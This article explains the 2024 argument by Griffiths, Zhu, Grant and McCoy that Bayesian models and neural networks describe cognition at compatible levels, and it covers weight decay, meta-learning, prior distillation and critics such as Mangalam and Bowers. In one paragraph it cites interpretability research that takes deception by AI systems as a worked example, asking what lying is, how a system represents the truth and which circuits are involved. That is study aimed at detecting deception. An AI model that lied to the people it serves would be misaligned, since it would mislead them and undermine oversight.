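# "Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines": Griffiths, Zhu, Grant and McCoy on Bayesian models and neural networks

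## Bayesian models and neural networks in cognitive science before 2023

Bayesian models of cognition explain what people conclude from limited evidence by calculating what a rational reasoner would conclude. Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely based on nerve cells, that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Cognitive scientists have used both to explain how people learn words, categories and causes, and have argued for decades over which explains more. The argument became more pressing in the 2010s, when neural networks overtook other methods in artificial intelligence.

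### Bayes' rule and the meaning of a new word

Most learning goes beyond what the evidence proves. A child who hears someone call a passing Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things or that one animal. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the probability of such hypotheses in the light of data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives to h before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability the learner gives to h after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis the learner considers, which makes the posteriors add up to 1. Because the prior and likelihood are multiplied, a hypothesis needs a fair amount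 of both to have a high posterior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Bayesian models uses the example of grey clouds on a summer day. Sunshine is common but seldom comes with grey clouds, and a forest fire would explain them but is rare, so rain is the most probable explanation.

In an example with invented numbers, a learner encounters the new word "fep" and considers two meanings: "Dalmatian", which covers 10 objects and has a prior probability of 0.2, and "dog", which covers 100 objects and has a prior of 0.8. The speaker draws examples at random from the objects the word covers, and may draw the same one twice. Any particular Dalmatian then has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn each time if "fep" means Dalmatian, and a 1 in 100 chance if it means dog.

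| Dalmatians seen | "Dalmatian": prior × likelihood | "Dog": prior × likelihood | Posterior of "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.00008 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0000008 | 99.6% |

Each Dalmatian multiplies the odds on the narrow meaning by ten. Three Dalmatians are also consistent with "dog", but a speaker with a hundred dogs to choose from would be unlikely to pick Dalmatians three times in a row. The likelihood measures how improbable those choices would be.

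The example is a simplified version of a model that Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested on adults and young children. In the adult experiment, 22 students saw one or three examples of a new word and then picked out the other things it applied to from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they extended the word to the everyday category (other dogs) 76% of the time, but after three examples of the same narrow kind they did so 16% of the time. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who only ruled out refuted meanings could not make this shift, because the extra examples rule out no further meanings. Counting associations would not help either, because "fep" has appeared with both dog features and Dalmatian features every time.

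The invented prior for "Dalmatian" is too high to fit these students, most of whom chose the wider meaning after one example. If the prior is lowered to 0.05, the posterior of "Dalmatian" is 34% after one example and 98% after three, which is closer to the students' choices. The prior determines the guess when there is little evidence, but here three examples are enough to outweigh it.

Other psychologists later reported that the narrowing effect reversed when learners saw the examples one after another instead of side by side. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve experiments with 50 adults each to find out why. When people did the one-example trials first, the effect was large under both kinds of presentation. When they did the three-example trials first, it vanished or slightly reversed. Their explanation is that someone who has just seen three Dalmatians does not treat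 the next one as the only example so far. The effect looks solid, but the formula doesn't specify what the learner counts as data, so the modeller has to decide.

### Inductive bias and structured priors

Inductive bias is whatever, other than the data, makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. In a Bayesian model, the prior expresses this bias. Every learner needs some inductive bias. For example, Xu and Tenenbaum consider a word learner who gives equal priors to all possible sets of objects. The likelihood would always favour the smallest set that contains the examples, which is just the examples themselves, so the learner would never apply a word to anything new.

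Hypotheses can be far more complex than word meanings. A modeller can write rules for building hypotheses out of small parts and give each step a probability. These hypotheses may be grammars (sets of rules for forming sentences), causal structures (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) or short programs in a made-up language. Each extra step multiplies the prior by a probability below 1, so longer constructions get lower priors. The learner therefore starts out preferring simple hypotheses, though the rules can generate infinitely many.

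This mattered because an older debate about structure and learning had stalled. According to the encyclopedia entry, researchers who believed in structured mental representations such as grammars tended to argue that much of the structure must be innate, while those who believed in learning tended to argue against the structure. With a prior over grammars, a researcher can ask which grammar a rational learner would infer from the sentences a child hears, and so how much of it must be innate.

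### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network is not given a list of hypotheses. Everything it learns is in the weights, which normally start out random.

Training requires a loss function, a measure of the network's error on its task. The network produces an output, and the loss function compares it with the correct one. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how much the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

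new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, describe a small network of this kind that learns facts about living things. Given "canary" and "can", it should activate "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". As training goes on, its internal patterns begin to separate plants from animals, and later one kind of animal from another, although no one has given it a classification. It also makes some childlike mistakes during training. If dogs are common in its training examples, it calls a goat "dog" for a while.

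Language models learn from text in the same way. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published a network that took in a stream of items one at a time and predicted the next, using a copy of its previous internal state as a record of context. A large language model also predicts the next item, but it has billions of weights and learns from an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The model learns grammar, facts and style only to the extent that they help lower this loss. Developers usually train the model further to make it a useful assistant.

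### Marr's levels and rational analysis

A Bayesian model and a neural network can give different kinds of description of the same behaviour. This distinction is usually explained using the three levels of analysis that Marr (1982) set out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision. The later argument that the two approaches are compatible depends on these levels. Marr held that a full understanding of any information-processing system must cover all three. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to solve it, perhaps only approximately. The implementation level concerns the physical form of those representations and procedures.

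Marr illustrates his three levels of analysis with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add, and why addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, which may be by using Arabic numerals, starting from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes what physically runs that method, which is wires and transistors in the register but a brain in a child who adds the same way.

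Marr thought the computational level mattered most. In his comparison, someone who looks only at neurons can no more explain perception than someone who looks only at feathers can explain how birds fly. Feathers and wing shapes start to make sense once one knows some aerodynamics. He still considered the other two levels necessary, and he described all three as loosely coupled, so a choice at one level influences the others but leaves many options open.

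The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a research method called rational analysis, which he set out in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991). Rational analysis explains behaviour by the problem it solves. Its predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment and depend little on assumptions about the structure of the mind. The researcher specifies the goal, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the behaviour that would best achieve the goal, and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the analysis and tries again.

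Memory is the best-developed case. If memory is well adapted, a fact should be easiest to recall when it is most likely to be needed. Anderson and a colleague used words in *New York Times* headlines as a sample of such needs, because a reader has to recall what a word refers to before deciding whether to read on. The pattern in which words recurred resembled the one in Anderson's model and roughly matched how well people remember. This partly answered a standing complaint, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on rational analysis, that theorists make up an environment to fit the behaviour and end with a "just-so" story. Most rational analyses have no comparable measurement of the environment.

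### The 2010 exchange

In 2010 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two articles, each with a reply to the other. McClelland and colleagues argued for connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind, while *Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2010) argued for Bayesian models.

Griffiths and colleagues wanted to start from the abstract problem and work down. They argued that a modeller who begins with a network has already assumed that knowledge consists of graded patterns with no explicit structure and that inductive biases are weak. A Bayesian modeller can try several kinds of structure and see which best fits people's behaviour. Their example was a task in which people learn that a few animals share some property and then judge whether all mammals have it. A model that arranged the animals in a tree predicted these judgements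 better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. The spatial model did better when the items were American cities and the property was having a certain kind of artifact nearby.

That is good evidence that people bring different assumptions to different subjects, but weaker evidence against neural networks, because both of the competing models were Bayesian. McClelland and colleagues could point to a network that also represents similarity differently depending on the context. It groups animals by kind for biological properties and arranges them along a single line for size.

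Transparency was a better argument for Bayesian models. Researchers may build a neural network that solves a problem but be unable to tell how it does so or which of its properties mattered. The assumptions in a Bayesian model are explicit, so a researcher can change one, see what follows, and recover from a mistake.

McClelland and colleagues began by comparing thought and language to an anthill, which can have an elaborate architecture even though no ant has a plan of it. Ants move grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up, and the passages form as a by-product. They argued that thought and language get their structure in a similar way, from many small adjustments of connections. In their view, hypotheses and grammars are scientists' summaries of the outcome, and are "sometimes helpful but often misleading".

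McClelland and colleagues' best argument was that a field that starts from the abstract problem may spend years on the wrong one. If a child learning to talk is not selecting a grammar, the optimal way to select one is irrelevant. They also gave the example of an error that infants of 8 to 10 months make. After finding a toy several times in one place, the infants watch someone hide it in another and still reach for the first. The traditional explanation is that they lack the belief that objects exist independently of their own actions. But the error can occur with no toy hidden, and it can disappear when the experimenter changes the infant's posture, so a theory of how reaching movements build up explains it better. McClelland and colleagues granted that Bayesian modellers had not concentrated on this task, so the example counts against a style of explanation more than against any actual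 model.

A stronger objection came from a study of how people learn which events go together. When participants had time to make explicit predictions, they drew causal inferences consistent with a rational analysis. When they had to respond very fast to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by something like gradual weight adjustment. Because the computational-level description was the same in both cases, it could not by itself explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues replied that they saw no inconsistency, because people can use different mechanisms under different demands. That is true, but it means that the difference has to be explained at a lower level.

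The two sides disagreed on one factual question, whether children can quickly reorganise their concepts when told something new. Griffiths and colleagues imagined a child who thinks dolphins are fish and hears from an adult that they are mammals. They argued that a learner with an explicit tree of categories can move dolphins to another branch at once, while a network cannot easily reorganise itself in response to one sentence. McClelland and colleagues doubted that children can either. They wrote that people memorise such statements, but that deep reorganisation of concepts takes years and the old knowledge persists alongside the new.

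Both sides accepted that probability matters, and Griffiths and colleagues did not claim that people carry out Bayes' rule in their heads. They illustrated this with a neural network. Its possible weight settings form a vast space of hypotheses, its error corresponds to the negative logarithm of a likelihood, and its prior is either uniform or favours small weights. Backpropagation moves towards a peak of the posterior through local adjustments, without listing the hypotheses, even though Bayesian inference over so large a space sounds absurd as a mental process. The two sides disagreed about whether the Bayesian description explains the network's success or merely restates it.

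### What deep learning changed

In 2010, Griffiths and colleagues wrote that the combination of structure and statistics was at the heart of almost all modern machine learning, and they took this as a sign that it was also the best route to human-level performance. This argument did not last as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, advanced. In 2012 a deep network nearly halved the previous best error rate on the hardest test of object recognition. Deep networks then became the dominant method in speech recognition and learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen.

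Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), some of them long-standing Bayesian modellers, argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people think by building causal models that explain the world, whereas the neural networks of the day recognised patterns and needed far more data than a child does. They expected later networks to look very different, perhaps with more inductive bias built in or learned from related tasks. By early 2023, language models trained to predict the next word could hold a conversation, explain a joke and write working programs, although their designers had given them no grammar and no explicit prior over hypotheses. Their success without explicit Bayesian machinery raised the question of why cognitive scientists should keep using Bayesian models of the mind.

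## The 2023–24 argument that the two approaches are complementary, and its reception

Thomas Griffiths, first author of the Bayesian article in the 2010 exchange, began to answer that question in an online talk to computer scientists at Cambridge on 24 May 2023. In the talk, *Bayes in the age of intelligent machines*, Griffiths (2023) argued that people had built intelligent systems they did not fully understand. Machine learning researchers therefore faced much the same problem as cognitive scientists, and could use Bayes' rule in the same way, as an abstract description of how an agent should solve a problem. On 16 November, he, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Erin Grant and R. Thomas McCoy posted a preprint under the same title that put an argument about human minds first. The final version, *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2024), appeared in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* 33(5)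 in October 2024.

### The steps of the argument

Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues want to show that the success of neural networks is no reason to give up Bayesian models of the mind. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Bayesian models describe the problem a mind solves and the ideal solution, which is Marr's computational level.
2. Neural network models typically describe procedures, representations and physical machinery, which are Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels.
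3. Theories at different levels can all be true of the same system if they are compatible. The procedures must come reasonably close to the ideal solution, and the machinery must carry out something like those procedures.
4. Neural networks can come reasonably close to Bayesian inference.
5. The success of neural networks is therefore no evidence against Bayesian models, and an explanation of thought can use both.

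The argument depends mostly on whether the two approaches are compatible. Theories at different levels of analysis can still conflict. If an engineer opens a cash register and finds circuits that multiply, the theory that the register adds is wrong, even though one claim is about wiring and the other about arithmetic. Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues recognize this, and most of their evidence concerns whether neural networks behave as Bayesian inference requires.

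This conclusion removes one reason to abandon Bayesian models but gives no reason to believe any particular one. It also does not address McClelland's 2010 complaint that a modeller who starts from the abstract problem may have picked the wrong problem.

Sorting the models into levels is less simple than the first two steps suggest. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a formalism does not inherently belong to one level. Bayes' rule can specify the best solution to a problem, but it would become a claim about procedure if someone proposed that people actually go through hypotheses and weigh each by its plausibility and fit.

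In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning supports a modest version of associationism, the old view that people learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild places this lesson at Marr's computational level because it concerns the learning problems that systems solve and the general form of their learning, regardless of how the systems are wired. If that is right, a theory drawn from neural networks could compete directly with a Bayesian one. The conflict may be partly about labels, since gradual adjustment sounds more like a procedure than a problem. Rothschild also grants in a footnote that the way networks learn can be interpreted in Bayesian terms.

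### Training as a search for probable weights

That interpretation starts with the loss function. Let w stand for all the weights in a network and d for its training data, so that a setting of the weights takes the place of the hypothesis in Bayes' rule. For a language model, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens:

P(d | w) = P(token 1 | w) × P(token 2 | token 1, w) × …

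Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(d | w) = loss on token 1 + loss on token 2 + …

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 gives the pair a probability of 0.005. Its total loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 5.3. The weights that minimise this loss make the training text most probable, so training maximises a likelihood.

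Networks that predict quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, usually minimise squared error instead. Suppose each true value y equals the network's output f plus random noise with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of standard deviation s. Then, for each example,

−log P(y | w) = (y − f)² / (2s²) + a constant

The constant does not depend on the weights, so minimising the squared error again maximises the likelihood.

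A likelihood is only half of Bayes' rule. The prior comes in through a practice called weight decay, in which every training step shrinks all the weights slightly. Engineers use it because it tends to help a network with examples it has not seen. To see the connection, suppose that before seeing any data a learner expects each weight to be near zero, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ (sigma). Writing |w|² for the sum of the squared weights, the prior is proportional to exp(−|w|²/(2σ²)). The posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior, so the most probable weights are those that minimise

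−log P(d | w) + |w|² / (2σ²)

The first term is the ordinary loss L. The second penalises large weights, and its slope with respect to any single weight w is w/σ². Putting both slopes into the usual training step gives

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w + w/σ²) = (1 − η/σ²) × w − η × ∂L/∂w

Each step now multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 before applying the update from the data. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the weights shrink by 1% per step. A narrower prior, with σ = 0.5, shrinks them by 4%. The loss here is summed over all the data, so it grows as examples are added while the penalty stays the same size. The prior therefore matters less as the dataset grows.

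Early stopping, which means making only a few passes through the data, has a similar effect. The weights normally start close to zero, and a few passes usually don't move them far. For simple loss functions, the number of steps times η acts roughly like σ², so a short training run resembles a narrow prior.

These results are well established, but they are too narrow to fully support the argument. The weight decay derivation holds exactly for the plain training step above, but developers of large language models mostly use methods that rescale the step for each weight separately and apply the decay outside that rescaling, so the decay no longer matches this prior exactly. A prior that favors small weights is also very different from one that favors simple grammars.

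The most important gap is that training finds one best set of weights, whereas Bayes' rule gives a posterior over all possible weights. In the "fep" example, after one Dalmatian is called a fep, the posterior probability is 71% that the word means "Dalmatian" and 29% that it means "dog". A learner who kept only the more probable hypothesis would be sure that a poodle is not a fep, while a Bayesian learner would give it a 29% chance of being one. A major purpose of Bayesian models of cognition is to account for graded judgements like this.

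### Networks that match Bayesian predictions

A network with a single set of weights can still make graded judgements if training has taught it how to respond to evidence. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how closely such a network matches a Bayes-optimal agent. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it learns new ones from few examples. In some tasks the network predicted the next outcome in a series, and in others it chose between options with unknown payoffs.

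If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of another head after 3 heads in 4 flips is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. Training a network on thousands of such coins pushes its prediction toward the same figure, because no other way of predicting has a lower average loss across all the coins. The network's weights stay fixed while it processes the flips of a new coin, so any information it gains about that coin must be in its changing internal activity.

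Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agents. They also compared the internal workings of the two and found that each could approximately simulate the other. Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues go slightly further, writing that the Bayesian posterior can be perfectly reconstructed from the information inside such networks.

This is better evidence of compatibility than weight decay is, because the networks reproduced the whole pattern of belief updating. But the tasks were small enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal answer, and the researchers tested the networks on the same range of tasks they had trained them on. The experiment shows that a network can learn to approximate Bayesian inference when its training rewards exactly that. It doesn't show whether children's experience, or the text that language models learn from,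 has the same effect.

### Grammars and programs without a claim about mechanism

Many Bayesian models of cognition contain grammars, causal diagrams or programs, and neural networks have no built-in equivalent. Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues concede that this would be a problem if the structures were claims about what is in people's heads. They propose treating the structures mainly as a way of specifying inductive biases. A modeller can use a grammar to say that learners favour languages with phrases inside phrases, without supposing that anyone's brain stores the grammar. Experiments can then test whether a network can acquire the same bias, and McCoy and Griffiths had developed a method called prior distillation for giving networks such biases.

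Some Bayesian modellers would not accept these terms, because they would have to give up part of their theory. Some work with a "probabilistic language of thought", in which people build complex ideas out of simple symbols, as a programmer builds a program, and learn by inferring which combination is probable. Read literally, that is a theory of the representations people think with. Lake, Ullman and colleagues also seemed to mean more than a bias when they argued in 2016 that people think by building causal models.

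Brenden Lake has since joined Griffiths in arguing for a similar view. With colleagues including McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb, they apply the levels argument to symbols in general. They challenge a line of reasoning that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made famous in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", which is easy to explain if the mind combines symbols by rules but hard if it only has associations. People can also produce endless new sentences and learn from very few examples. These abilities used to count as evidence that human thought uses symbols.

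Griffiths, Lake and colleagues reply that neural networks now do similar things. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. If a system without built-in symbols can do this, the behaviour is weak evidence for symbols in the human mind. They still place symbols at the computational level, because the networks learned these abilities from language, computer code and other products of symbolic systems.

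The 2024 argument was only that Bayesian modellers need not claim that symbols are part of the mechanism. In 2025 the authors go further and argue that the traditional evidence for such a claim is no longer convincing. They leave one possibility open, which is that networks may have developed symbolic machinery during training. Researchers have found components inside language models that copy items regardless of content, as a rule with variables would. If enough of the machinery works this way, symbols will be part of the explanation at the algorithmic level after all.

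The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The authors estimate that a child learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of tokens. Networks trained on as much language as a child encounters do not yet show strong symbolic abilities. The networks that do show them have trained on far more, so they can undermine an argument for symbols in the human mind without showing how humans achieve the same abilities.

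### Uses of the argument since 2024

Griffiths made the broadest version of the argument in *The Laws of Thought* (2026), a book for general readers that adds logic to Bayesian models and neural networks. Logic rules out some of the ways the world might be, and probability theory extends it by giving each remaining possibility a number. Both describe ideal reasoning, and neural networks explain how a physical system might approximate it. In a podcast interview about the book, Brain Inspired's *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (2026), he used large language models to illustrate how the three fit together. Such a model is a neural network that approximates a probability distribution over text, which comes from a symbolic system. He thought the abstract account of ideal reasoning was already in good shape, but said that researchers were still working out how to build systems that approximate it well, and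 how humans and artificial systems differ in the way they approximate it.

Researchers outside Griffiths's circle have taken up Marr's levels of analysis more than the Bayesian claim. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend the levels to researchers who try to explain what neural networks do from their internal structure. They cite a 2023 work by Griffiths and co-authors, probably the preprint, for the view that full understanding requires all three levels. Their main example is deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying and what purpose it serves; at the algorithmic level, how the system represents the truth and the intention to hide it; and at the implementation level, which circuits are involved. They find that most research has started with the circuits and neglected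 the system's goal. This advice could be good even if networks were nothing like Bayesian reasoners.

The two approaches are still often separate in everyday research, even if they are compatible in principle. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) write in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* that researchers must often choose between Bayesian models, which oversimplify, and neural networks, which can capture messy behaviour but are hard to build chosen assumptions into.

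### The objection that Bayesian models can fit anything

There appears to be no published reply to the 2024 paper as a whole. The most relevant criticism addresses a different claim, that the brain carries out or approximates Bayesian inference. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, argues that this hypothesis is so flexible that no result could refute it. When people's behaviour departs from the Bayesian ideal, a modeller can change the prior, blame limited mental capacity, or say that people only act as if they were Bayesian. When neural recordings conflict with the hypothesis, the modeller can move to another level of analysis. In one of Mangalam's cases, single-neuron recordings in monkeys did not show an effect predicted by a Bayesian theory of perception, and the theory's defenders answered that the effect might exist at another scale.

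Others had made this complaint before. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) asked Bayesian modellers to separate advances in their mathematics from advances in psychological theory. In a short 2019 commentary, *The Bayesian brain*, Rahnev complained that nobody had defined the term. He proposed reserving it for the view that brains literally are Bayesian machines, and said there was no evidence for that view.

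Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues do not hold that view, and Mangalam does not object to Bayesian models as descriptions of a task. But Mangalam's criticism could still apply to the 2024 argument. Mangalam also writes that theories that "stay permanently at the computational level become theology", because they must eventually connect with biology. And the 2024 argument can avoid refutation in just the way Mangalam describes. Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues write that even if networks turn out not to follow Bayes' rule with any prior, the ideal is still a useful starting point, and systematic departures from it would suggest approximate inference with limited resources. If compatibility is supported both when networks match Bayes' rule and when they depart from it, it has not been tested.

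Whether the reply works depends on how much "limited resources" rules out. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, had tried to define this precisely with resource-rational analysis. The researcher looks for the best procedure, taking into account the time and effort it requires, rather than the best answer. Suppose the evidence makes option A 70% likely to be right and option B 30%. An ideal reasoner always picks A and is right 70% of the time. For someone who can't calculate the probabilities, A might come to mind 70% of the time and B 30%. Choosing the first option that comes to mind makes that person right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Waiting until three have come to mind and choosing the majority raises this to 61%. Tripling the effort gains about three percentage points, which may not be worth it.

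This account predicts that people's choices will vary in proportion to the probabilities and become more consistent when more is at stake, and either prediction could be wrong. The account becomes the excuse that Mangalam objects to only if the modeller chooses the penalty for effort after seeing the data, to fit them.

The same goes for priors and likelihoods, and here Mangalam overstates the case by saying that researchers typically infer them from the behaviour the models are meant to explain. In one of Mangalam's examples, a well-known 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, people judged the height of an object by sight and touch together. Ernst and Banks measured how reliable each sense was on its own and used those measurements to predict how people would combine the two. Anderson's use of newspaper headlines to estimate what people need to remember was a similar safeguard.

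Lake, Jagadish and Jiang more recently tested how much freedom a Bayesian model gains from adjustable priors. In their task, people see a few numbers from a hidden computer program and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 it would produce. The standard Bayesian model of the task has 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers from 50 to 60". They adjusted the prior of every hypothesis to fit people's judgements about 178 sets of numbers, then tested the model on 51 new sets.

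| Model | Correlation with people's judgements on new sets |
|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Bayesian model with every prior fitted | 0.67 |
| Bayesian model with every prior and likelihood fitted | 0.78 |
| Neural network trained to imitate the Bayesian model, then on people's judgements | 0.81 |

Thousands of adjustable priors made almost no difference, so this model cannot fit just any behavior. Mangalam's worry is more justified when the likelihoods are adjustable too. That version had more than half a million free parameters and came close to the neural network, but it kept little of the original theory of how people reason.

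Given 66 and 78, the original model favoured "multiples of 6" with a posterior of 0.53, but most people missed that rule or found it unconvincing. After training on people's judgements, the network relied much more on whether numbers were even or odd and on their last digits. Limited resources could explain this, since it is easier to see that a number is even than to work out whether it is a multiple of 6. This explanation was devised after the result, but an experimenter could test it by giving people more time or a calculator and seeing whether "multiples of 6" becomes more popular.

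## Whether a neural network can be given a Bayesian prior, 2018 to 2026

The 2024 argument that Bayesian models and neural networks are compatible is weakest for priors defined by grammars and programs, because it requires networks without such structures to acquire the inductive biases that the structures describe. Griffiths and his co-authors offer one demonstration, in language learning, and expect similar results with other structured priors to supply "the last piece of evidence" that the two approaches are complementary.

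Critics have since disputed what the demonstration shows, partly because it raises three separate questions: whether the network has any prior, whether it has the one the modeller intended, and whether it generalises as the Bayesian model does. A network could do well on a test because of a helpful bias that nobody intended, or have roughly the right bias and still make errors on unfamiliar cases.

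### Starting weights as a prior

The demonstration uses model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017. In the coin-flip experiments of Mikulik and colleagues, the weights stayed fixed while the network took in a new task. In MAML the weights change with each new task, and the network's earlier experience determines where they start. Write θ (theta) for the starting weights. On each practice task, the network takes one or a few ordinary training steps on a handful of examples. With one step of size α, this gives new weights φ (phi):

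φ = θ − α × (slope of the loss at θ)

The procedure then measures the loss of φ on other examples of the same task and adjusts θ so that this loss would have been lower. After many tasks, a network that starts from θ can learn a new task with little training.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, interpreted this as a kind of Bayesian inference in which a learner uses many related tasks to estimate the prior for the next one. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. In the formal version, each task has its own weights φ, which come from a prior that depends on θ. The learner looks for the θ that makes the data from all the tasks most probable:

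P(all data | θ) = product over tasks of ∫ P(task data | φ) × P(φ | θ) dφ

The integral runs over every possible setting of the weights, which is too much to compute for a large network. MAML replaces it with an estimate based on a single setting, φ, found in a few training steps.

Because training stops so soon, φ stays near θ, much as it would under a prior centred on θ. Suppose a network's only weight starts at 2, the new examples fit best at 10, and each training step covers half the remaining distance. One step takes the weight to 6 and two steps take it to 8. A Bayesian learner whose prior peaks at 2 also arrives at 6 if the prior is as precise as the data, and at 8 if it is a third as precise. Ten steps take the weight to 9.99, and the prior then has almost no influence.

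Grant and colleagues show that the match is exact for linear regression with squared error and a Gaussian prior. For nonlinear models, which include all the networks discussed below, they claim only that training reaches weights at the peak of an implicit posterior, whose prior has no known formula. This is a reason to say that a meta-trained network has a prior in some loose sense, but it doesn't show what that prior favours.

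### From a grammar to a set of starting weights

McCoy and Griffiths (2023) developed prior distillation from this idea in a preprint. The final version, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), appeared in *Nature Communications*. They based their work on a Bayesian learner that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had published in 2022. It learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule, by searching for a simple rule that would generate the strings it has seen. For example, from a, aa and aaa, it infers that the language allows any number of a's.

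Prior distillation begins with a prior over such languages. A random process assembles rules from building blocks such as "join", "either/or" and "repeat", and rules with fewer blocks are more probable. The rule (AB)+ means one or more copies of AB. The English phrase "under the vase on the table in the library" has a similar pattern, where A is a preposition and B is a noun phrase. McCoy and Griffiths added blocks for nesting one pair inside another, as in AABB, and for synchrony, which keeps separate parts of a string in step.

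The next step is to draw 25,000 languages from this prior and generate strings from each. The network receives only these strings, not the rules that produced them. For example, if the language is (AB)+ and each AB has an even chance of being followed by another, half the strings are AB, a quarter are ABAB and an eighth are ABABAB.

Meta-learning then adjusts the network's starting weights. In an episode with (AB)+, the procedure copies the network and trains the copy on 10 to 200 strings to predict each next symbol. It tests the copy on 1,000 more strings, then changes the original's starting weights so that a new copy would learn (AB)+ better. The next episode uses another language. McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, acquired the prior less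 well. McCoy and Griffiths do not suggest that people get their biases this way.

They tested the distilled network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which had appeared in meta-training, and repeated the experiment 40 times. They measured performance with the F-score, which combines the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces. A perfect score is 1. The distilled network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The distilled network took between 10 milliseconds and 5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between 1 minute and 7 days.

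The two learners had different priors, which complicates the comparison. McCoy and Griffiths found that 94.4% of the languages they drew from Yang and Piantadosi's prior contained only one string, which made them poor practice material, so they wrote their own prior. Yang and Piantadosi's program did worse with the new prior's building blocks than with its original ones. The similar scores therefore show that the network learns about as efficiently as a good Bayesian learner, but not that it reproduces that learner's prior.

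This speed let McCoy and Griffiths try English, which would have taken the Bayesian learner too long to be practical. They trained networks on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to their children and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each point. The distilled network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75 (lower is better), a statistically reliable but tiny difference. A prior adds little with that much text, and distillation often helped more when McCoy and Griffiths cut the training text or changed the size of the network.

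The prior had a clearer effect on recursion. The distilled network was usually better at telling well-formed sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" from ill-formed ones such as "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". On one of four broader grammar tests, its advantage disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths removed the recursion items, leaving accuracies of 73.1% and 73.3%.

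Bowers (2025), in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The results for the full set of text, at least, support him, since the ordinary network learned almost as well from the same data. The evidence is stronger for formal languages, where distillation gave the network a useful bias toward structured rules without any built-in grammar, which is what the 2024 argument required.

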